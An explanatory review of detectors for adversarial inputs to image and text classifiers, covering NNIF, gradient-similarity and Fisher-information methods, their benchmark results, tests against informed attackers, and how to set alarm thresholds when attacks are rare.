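Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) proposed a detector called NNIF (Nearest Neighbor Influence Functions) in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*. They observed that the most helpful training images for a normal image are usually close to it in the network's embedding, while those for an adversarial image tend to be much farther away.

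The gradients of the network's last layer suggest why. Let a be the embedding of an example, p the vector of predicted probabilities, and y a vector with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is the table of products (p − y)aᵀ, so the dot product of the gradients on two examples is

[(p − y)·(p' − y')] × (a·a').

The first factor is positive if the two examples have the same label and usually negative if they don't. The second is large if their embeddings are similar. NNIF labels the query with the model's predicted class, so the helpful images for a normal photograph of a cat are mostly cats with similar embeddings. If an attack changes the prediction to "frog", the helpful images are mostly frogs, but the embedding of the altered photograph may still be far from those of most frogs. This explanation is incomplete because the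 Hessian also affects the ranking.

### How NNIF works

1. Take validation images that the model classifies correctly, and attack each one to get an adversarial version.
2. For each normal and adversarial image, compute the influence scores of the training images, using the predicted class as the label.
3. Select the M most helpful and the M most harmful training images.
4. Sort all the training images by their distance from the query in the embedding, and record the rank and distance of each selected image. The other layers of the network can supply further ranks and distances.
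5. Train a logistic regression on these numbers to tell normal images from adversarial ones.

For a new input, the detector repeats the middle three steps and applies the logistic regression. The table shows invented values for M = 3 and 49,000 training images.

| | Normal image, predicted "cat" | Attacked version, predicted "frog" |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the helpful images | 2, 6, 15 | 840, 2,300, 5,100 |
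| Distances to the helpful images | 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 | 3.9, 4.4, 5.0 |
| Ranks of the harmful images | 9,800, 21,000, 30,500 | 7,200, 18,000, 33,000 |
| Distances to the harmful images | 6.2, 7.5, 8.3 | 5.6, 6.9, 8.1 |

The average distance to the helpful images is 1.3 for the normal image and 4.4 for the attacked one, so a cutoff between these values would separate them. The harmful images are far away in both cases. In the actual experiments, M was between 30 and 500.

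### Results on images

Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They used six attacks that targeted only the classifier, not the detector. FGSM changes every pixel in a single step, and PGD takes many small steps. DeepFool moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary. CW and EAD search for a very small change that fools the classifier, and JSMA changes only a few pixels.

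They compared NNIF with three other detectors. Deep nearest neighbours checks the labels of the training images closest to the input. LID measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the network's activations are from the nearest class average, allowing for their normal spread. They fitted each detector separately to each attack. The table gives each detector's AUC on CIFAR-100. An AUC of 50 percent is chance.

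| Detector | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | CW | PGD | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep nearest neighbours | 93.7% | 83.5% | 76.7% | 93.8% | 73.8% | 78.4% |
| LID | 92.3% | 78.6% | 51.6% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 51.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.9% | 96.4% | 62.1% | 74.4% | 78.5% | 62.9% |
| NNIF | 100.0% | 97.5% | 77.2% | 96.5% | 96.6% | 74.9% |

NNIF had the highest AUC, or tied for it, in 15 of 18 comparisons across the three datasets. Its AUC was always above 95 percent on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but the Mahalanobis detector was never more than six points behind. NNIF's advantage was much larger on CIFAR-100, although deep nearest neighbours did better there against the EAD attack.

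Cohen and colleagues fitted the detector to one kind of feature at a time to find out which kinds mattered. They ran this test on CIFAR-10, using only the embedding layer.

| Features | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances to helpful images | 84.2% | 97.4% | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Ranks of helpful images | 64.9% | 85.3% | 98.3% | 81.9% |
| Distances to harmful images | 79.0% | 83.2% | 82.1% | 90.0% |
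| Ranks of harmful images | 51.4% | 51.9% | 66.1% | 53.1% |
| All four | 87.8% | 97.7% | 99.8% | 99.1% |

The distances to the helpful images account for nearly all of the detector's accuracy. A cutoff on this one kind of feature is simpler to deploy than a trained classifier. But the result also raises a doubt about the explanation, because the ranks test more directly whether helpful images are near neighbours, and they did worse. An input that is far from all the training data would also be far from its helpful images, and detecting that doesn't require influence scores. Deep nearest neighbours, which doesn't use influence scores, scored 87.8, 95.4, 95.8 and 96.9 percent on the same four attacks. A useful further test would replace the helpful images with random training images of the predicted class.

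### Unseen attacks and computation

A defender rarely knows which attack to expect. Cohen and colleagues therefore fitted the detectors to FGSM alone and tested them on the other five attacks. The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Fitted to | JSMA | DeepFool | CW | PGD | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNIF, all layers | The same attack | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.3% | 95.1% |
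| NNIF, all layers | FGSM | 92.8% | 79.8% | 84.4% | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| NNIF, embedding only | FGSM | 94.8% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 93.9% | 87.0% |
| Deep nearest neighbours | FGSM | 94.9% | 95.2% | 96.8% | 85.1% | 83.3% |

Using every layer made NNIF much worse on unseen attacks, even though it usually helped on known ones. The extra features probably let the logistic regression fit details specific to FGSM. Using only the embedding is safer when the attack is unknown.

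NNIF also needs a lot of computation. Fitting it to one attack means scoring 49,000 training images for each of up to 1,000 normal and 1,000 adversarial images, which is up to 98 million scores. Each new input needs another 49,000 scores. To save time, Cohen and colleagues scored only a random 10,000 training images for each test image, and they say real-time use would still require much faster computation. Storing compressed gradients, as methods such as LoGra do, would help.

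### Gradient similarity

Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018), in *Gradient Similarity*, had earlier built a detector that uses the dot product of the gradients without the Hessian. They separated this product into the length of the input's gradient and the cosine of its angle with each training gradient.

The paper justifies leaving out the Hessian with a test on 1,000 handwritten digits. Multiplying their gradients by an estimate of H⁻¹ barely changed the directions (the cosines were above 0.999) and made every gradient about 100 times shorter. If the estimate were accurate, the loss would curve by almost the same amount in all the directions that matter, which would be very unusual for a neural network. More likely, heavy damping or stopping the solver early made the estimate act like division by a constant, so the test is weak evidence that curvature can be ignored.

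The detector worked well anyway. Most adversarial inputs had longer gradients than the originals, because they were close to a decision boundary. The exception was BIM-B, an attack that keeps altering the input after the prediction has changed. On CIFAR2, a dataset made from two classes of CIFAR-10, only 2 percent of BIM-B's images had longer gradients than the originals. The cosines were more consistent, since an input's highest cosine with any training example usually fell under every attack.

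A logistic regression on the cosines had an AUC of 99 to 100 percent for every attack on handwritten digits, CIFAR2 and a dataset of Android malware. When Dhaliwal and Shintre fitted the regression without one attack and tested it on that attack, accuracy was above 93 percent in every case except BIM-B on handwritten digits, where it was 78 percent.

### Detectors that use Fisher information

Other detectors use the Fisher information matrix of the predictions instead of comparing the input with training examples. They don't use FI, which gives the same ranking as the model's confidence when computed for a whole image.

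Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, computed the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix for changes to the input. Among 800 images, those with a larger top eigenvalue generally needed a smaller change to fool the network. The eigenvalues also grew as an attack altered an image. The researchers then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the 20 largest eigenvalues of normal, noisy and adversarial images. With ten classes, the matrix has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, so at least 11 of the 20 features could contain only rounding error.

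The AUC was 93 to 99 percent on MNIST and 80 to 99 percent on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. In nine of ten comparisons, this was higher than the AUC of an earlier detector that combined the density of the training data with the model's uncertainty. When Zhao and colleagues trained the random forest on one attack and tested it on another, the AUC on MNIST was still between 89 and 99 percent.

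Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, used derivatives with respect to the network's weights instead. Their simplest score is the trace of the matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. With two classes, the trace equals

p(1 − p) × ‖∇u‖²,

where p is the probability of the predicted class and ∇u is the gradient of the logit. Like the eigenvalues, this score shrinks when the model is very confident, so a fair test should check whether it finds anything that low confidence alone would miss.

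On MNIST, the trace had an AUC of 94 percent, and two related scores had AUCs of 92 to 93 percent. About half of the attacks had failed to change the prediction, but Martin and Elster still counted those images as adversarial. They also used the matrix to map which pixels mattered. On MNIST the maps were much stronger for adversarial images than for normal ones, but on CIFAR-10 the difference was smaller.

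### Adapting NNIF to text

An attack on text has to change whole characters or words. In one example from *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples* (Tonni and Dras, 2023), replacing "visits" with "trips" and "appropriate" with "adequate" changed the model's classification of a film review from positive to negative.

They applied NNIF to BERT, a language model, after fine-tuning it on two tasks. The first was to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The second, from the MultiNLI dataset, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each input, they scored 6,000 random training examples and used M = 500. The table gives detection accuracy on data that is half normal and half adversarial.

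| Task and kind of attack | NNIF | Mahalanobis | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, changed characters | 100% | 91.7% | 89.4% |
| Film reviews, changed words | 89.9% | 81.5% | 88.8% |
| Sentence pairs, changed characters | 74.5% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| Sentence pairs, changed words | 73.5% | 62.1% | 69.7% |

The test sets contained at most about 2,000 texts, so differences of a point or so could be due to chance. NNIF was clearly ahead in two of the four rows, and no other detector was clearly ahead of it in any. On sentence pairs, it was still wrong about a quarter of the time.

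Influence scores seem to contribute more for text than for images. Tonni and Dras took 1,000 texts and their altered versions, and tried to separate the training examples linked to the original texts from those linked to the altered ones. For film reviews with changed words, they reached 78 percent accuracy using the most influential examples and 56 percent using the nearest neighbours. The influential examples were also easier to separate for both kinds of character changes. For sentence pairs with changed words, accuracy was 56 percent with either set of examples.

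### Attackers who know about the detector

All the results so far come from attacks on the classifier alone. Detectors also make errors, and an attacker who knows how the detector works can look for inputs that both it and the classifier get wrong. The detection rate for attackers who don't know about the detector therefore does not reliably predict the rate for those who know how it works.

Cohen and colleagues tested NNIF against a modified CW attack whose designer knew the method and the training data but not the parameters of the fitted detector. The table compares the detector's accuracy on the ordinary and modified attacks.

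| Dataset | Ordinary attack | Modified attack | Modified attacks that failed to change the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.95% | 90.81% | 14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.42% | 91.15% | 1% |
| SVHN | 94.65% | 75.21% | 54% |

The NNIF paper concludes that its detector is robust to informed attackers, but the test is too limited to support this. The modified attack considered only one layer and one kind of feature, and used a rough substitute for the detector's actual score. On CIFAR-100, it was almost six points easier to detect than the ordinary attack. This suggests that it was poorly designed, because an informed attacker can always fall back on the ordinary attack. When the researchers restricted the detector to distances, the feature that the attack was designed for, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 74 to 65 percent.

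On SVHN, accuracy fell by 19 points. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because the modified attack succeeded on fewer than half of the images, so only the hardest cases were left to detect.

Dhaliwal and Shintre ran a harder test, in which the attacker knew the features and the thresholds. On handwritten digits, the AUC fell to between 87 and 96 percent, and the attacks had to alter the images more. On the CIFAR2 photographs, it fell from at least 99 percent to between 50 and 59 percent, which is close to chance. So robustness on handwritten digits is poor evidence of robustness on photographs.

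There is also a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims about detection. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a robust detector could be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose a detector accepts clean inputs and rejects every misclassified input within a distance ε of a clean one. If someone moves a clean input by up to ε/2, the new classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of the result for one that the detector accepts, and returns the original model's answer for that input. The search must succeed because the clean original is within range. Any accepted input it finds is at most ε from the original, so the model's answer is correct.

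The search would take far too long to be practical, but it gives a way to check published claims. If a detector works at distance ε, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 must exist. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, so those results were probably overstated.

Recent papers are more likely to include attacks designed with knowledge of the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026) tests its detector against attacks that target the classifier and the detector together, because detectors that look reliable against ordinary attacks can often be bypassed. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which detects inconsistencies between a network's layers, includes attackers with full knowledge of both the classifier and the detection method. A good test should use several kinds of attack and take into account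 the whole detector, including its threshold. If a supposedly stronger attack is easier to detect, the attack needs improving before the result can count as evidence for the detector.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use influence without needing the original training data or any examples of attacks. Their method has four steps:

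1. Collect a small trusted set of inputs that the model handles normally.
2. Move the model's parameters around their trained values in many small random steps, staying in a region where the loss on clean data is low.
3. After each step, record the loss on every trusted example and on the new input, using the class that the original model predicted.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example. If the correlations are all low, flag the input.

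If the losses on two inputs depend on the same parameters in the same way, they rise and fall together as those parameters change. The covariance of the losses approximates the damped influence score. Using the correlation instead removes the effect of gradient length, much as normalising the gradients does.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC was 98.2 percent for PGD, 97.2 percent for AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks), 88.8 percent for Square, which doesn't use gradients, and 88.0 percent for FGSM. These figures are encouraging because the detector saw no attacks during setup. But they come from a version that compares many new inputs with each other, so they don't show how well the method would work on one input at a time. The paper is mainly about backdoors and describes its evidence on adversarial inputs as preliminary. Its theory assumes an attacker has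 hidden a behaviour in the flat directions of the loss, so it doesn't explain why the method works on a model nobody has tampered with.

The method took 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 random steps, or about 0.015 seconds with 250, which was usually enough. For language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, it took 12 and 26 seconds per text. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a faster detector first and using the method only on the inputs it flags.

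*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) proposes a detector that uses heatmaps of the parts of an image that matter for a prediction. For each class, the detector makes one summary heatmap from clean images and another from adversarial images that the model assigns to that class. It flags a new input as adversarial if the input's heatmap overlaps more with the adversarial summary than with the clean one. Like NNIF, the detector requires examples of attacks.

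Influence-based detectors are hard to compare with the best current detectors because papers use different attacks, models and competitors. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares its method with six others published between 2017 and 2024, none of which uses influence. *Learning to Verify* (2026) reports that its method had the best results among the detectors it tested against informed attackers on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another set of photographs. However, a version without the "signature" in the paper's title had a higher AUC against those attackers.

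Another approach is to test a batch of inputs instead of judging each one. In *USAD* (2026), a test of this kind detected 82 percent of adversarial batches with only ten images each, even though the attacks were designed to evade it. Larger batches were easier to detect. But the test can't identify which images are adversarial, and it becomes less sensitive as the share of clean images in the batch grows. It therefore works best against an attacker who sends many altered inputs together.

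### Setting a threshold when attacks are rare

Every detector needs a score threshold above which it raises an alarm. The usual method is to score clean inputs and choose the threshold that wrongly flags a fixed share of them. *Learning to Verify* uses 5 percent, and *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses 2 percent. When adversarial inputs are rare, even these rates can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

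Suppose a service receives a million images a day, of which 100 are adversarial. Suppose also that its detector has an AUC of 96.6 percent, the same as NNIF's against PGD on CIFAR-100, and that the scores of normal and adversarial images follow normal distributions with equal spread. The table shows the results for four thresholds.

| Normal images flagged | False alarms per day | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
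|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 83 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 60 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 31 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 13 | 11% |

With the first threshold, the detector raises about 600 false alarms for every real one. On a test set that is half adversarial, like the one in the sparse autoencoder paper, 94 percent of its alarms at the same threshold would be real. Precision on such a test set is therefore a poor guide to performance in use. AUC has a similar drawback because it averages over all thresholds, including those that would flag half of the normal images.

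Developers should choose the detector's threshold by starting from the number of alarms that people can handle. If a system receives a million images a day and reviewers can check 200, the threshold should flag about 0.02 percent of normal inputs. Estimating such a small rate requires many clean inputs that were not used to fit the detector. A sample of 50,000 would contain about ten false alarms, which is enough for a rough estimate, while a sample of 300 with no false alarms would be compatible with a rate as high as 1 percent. The clean inputs should come from real use, since blurred or unusual photographs may score higher than benchmark images.

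The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. Moving from the second row of the table to the first catches 23 more attacks a day but also raises about 40,000 more false alarms, or more than 1,700 for each extra attack caught. This may be worthwhile if the user only has to take another photograph after an alarm, but not if the alarm locks an account.

Running a slower detector only on the images that a fast one flags can reduce false alarms. If the fast detector flags 5 percent of a million normal images a day and the slower one flags 1 percent of those, about 500 false alarms remain. At 0.12 seconds per image, the second check would take less than two hours a day on one GPU, compared with 33 hours for all the images. This calculation assumes that the detectors make independent errors. If the same unusual photographs confuse both, there will be more false alarms, so the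 developer should measure the rate by running clean inputs through the two detectors together. The pair can also miss more attacks than either detector alone, because both must flag an attack for it to be caught. If each detector catches 80 percent of attacks independently, the pair catches only 64 percent.
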